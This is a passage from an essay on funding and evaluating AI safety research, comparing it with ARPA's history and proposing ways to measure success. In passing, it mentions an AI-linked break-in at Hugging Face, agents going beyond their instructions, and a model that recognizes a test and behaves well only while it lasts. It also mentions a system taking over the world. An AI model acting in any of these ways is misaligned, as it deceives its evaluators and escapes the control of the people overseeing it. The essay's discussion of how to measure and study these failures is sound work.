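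However, ARPA's history in the 1970s suggests that practical uses protect only part of a field. Under Heilmeier, Feigenbaum's applied programs did well while McCarthy's formal reasoning lost support. AI safety could divide in a similar way:

- Work on monitoring agents, limiting what they can reach and testing whether they can hack has an obvious use now.
- Research on how to control systems far more capable than people is useful mainly if such systems are coming. A break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that AI can behave in ways its makers don't intend, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is close or that today's theoretical work would help.

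Ordinary security companies could also compete for the first kind of work. A government worried about hacking might fund its cybersecurity agency rather than alignment researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute, with its new name, is better placed to win such funding than a small group of theorists.

The incidents could therefore prevent a collapse of the whole field while doing little to protect the people whose funding depends most on forecasts. The best test would be a year without a serious incident, perhaps 2027 or 2028. If funders kept paying for alignment theory through that year, the field would have support that depends on neither forecasts nor recent bad news. Theorists would be in McCarthy's position if funders kept paying only for testing and security.

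### How a field can show that it prevented something

Success in AI safety research is harder to see than a self-driving vehicle following the road. If the research succeeds, a disaster doesn't happen, and a sceptic can always say that it was never going to. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* pointed out that the forecasters could check test scores and revenue but could not grade a claim of alignment "until something goes properly wrong."

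Safety researchers are in an awkward position with their funders, because their research seems ineffective if there are many incidents and unnecessary if there are none.

Other fields have dealt with this problem. The engineers of the automatic landing system that Lighthill admired could show in advance that crashes would be extremely rare by studying how each part failed and combining the results. DARPA's later speech programme won back support with regular tests on material the researchers hadn't seen.

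Safety researchers can copy this for common, minor failures. They can measure how often an agent goes beyond its instructions, change the training or the controls, and measure again. A funder who sees the rate fall from one in a hundred tasks to one in ten thousand has evidence that the work helped. The landing comparison fails for rarer and larger dangers, such as a system taking over the world, because nobody can run millions of trials of them. Landings are also much alike, while a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, including recognizing a test and behaving well only while it lasts.

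Researchers could partly test whether measured rates of small failures help predict large ones. They could use tests of current models to predict how many incidents the next generation will cause, publish that prediction, and then count the incidents after release. If such predictions stayed accurate as models became more capable, funders would have a reason to trust the methods before a disaster. If the predictions were repeatedly wrong, safety research would be harder to defend on its results, and its funding would depend even more on forecasts.

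A successful slowdown would also make the forecasts harder to judge. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically possible. If companies slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecast won't have failed, because its condition wasn't met. But newspapers that confused a most likely year with a median will probably overlook the condition too.

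Measurements made before, during and after a slowdown would help show whether it caused a delay. According to *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed publishing the perplexity of its base models over time, which could serve this purpose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it wasn't trained on, so a lower figure is better. If the figure fell quickly before the slowdown, levelled off during it and began falling again afterwards, a delay in 2027 would be much easier to attribute to the slowdown. If it levelled off before anyone slowed down, critics would have good evidence that AI progress was already losing momentum.
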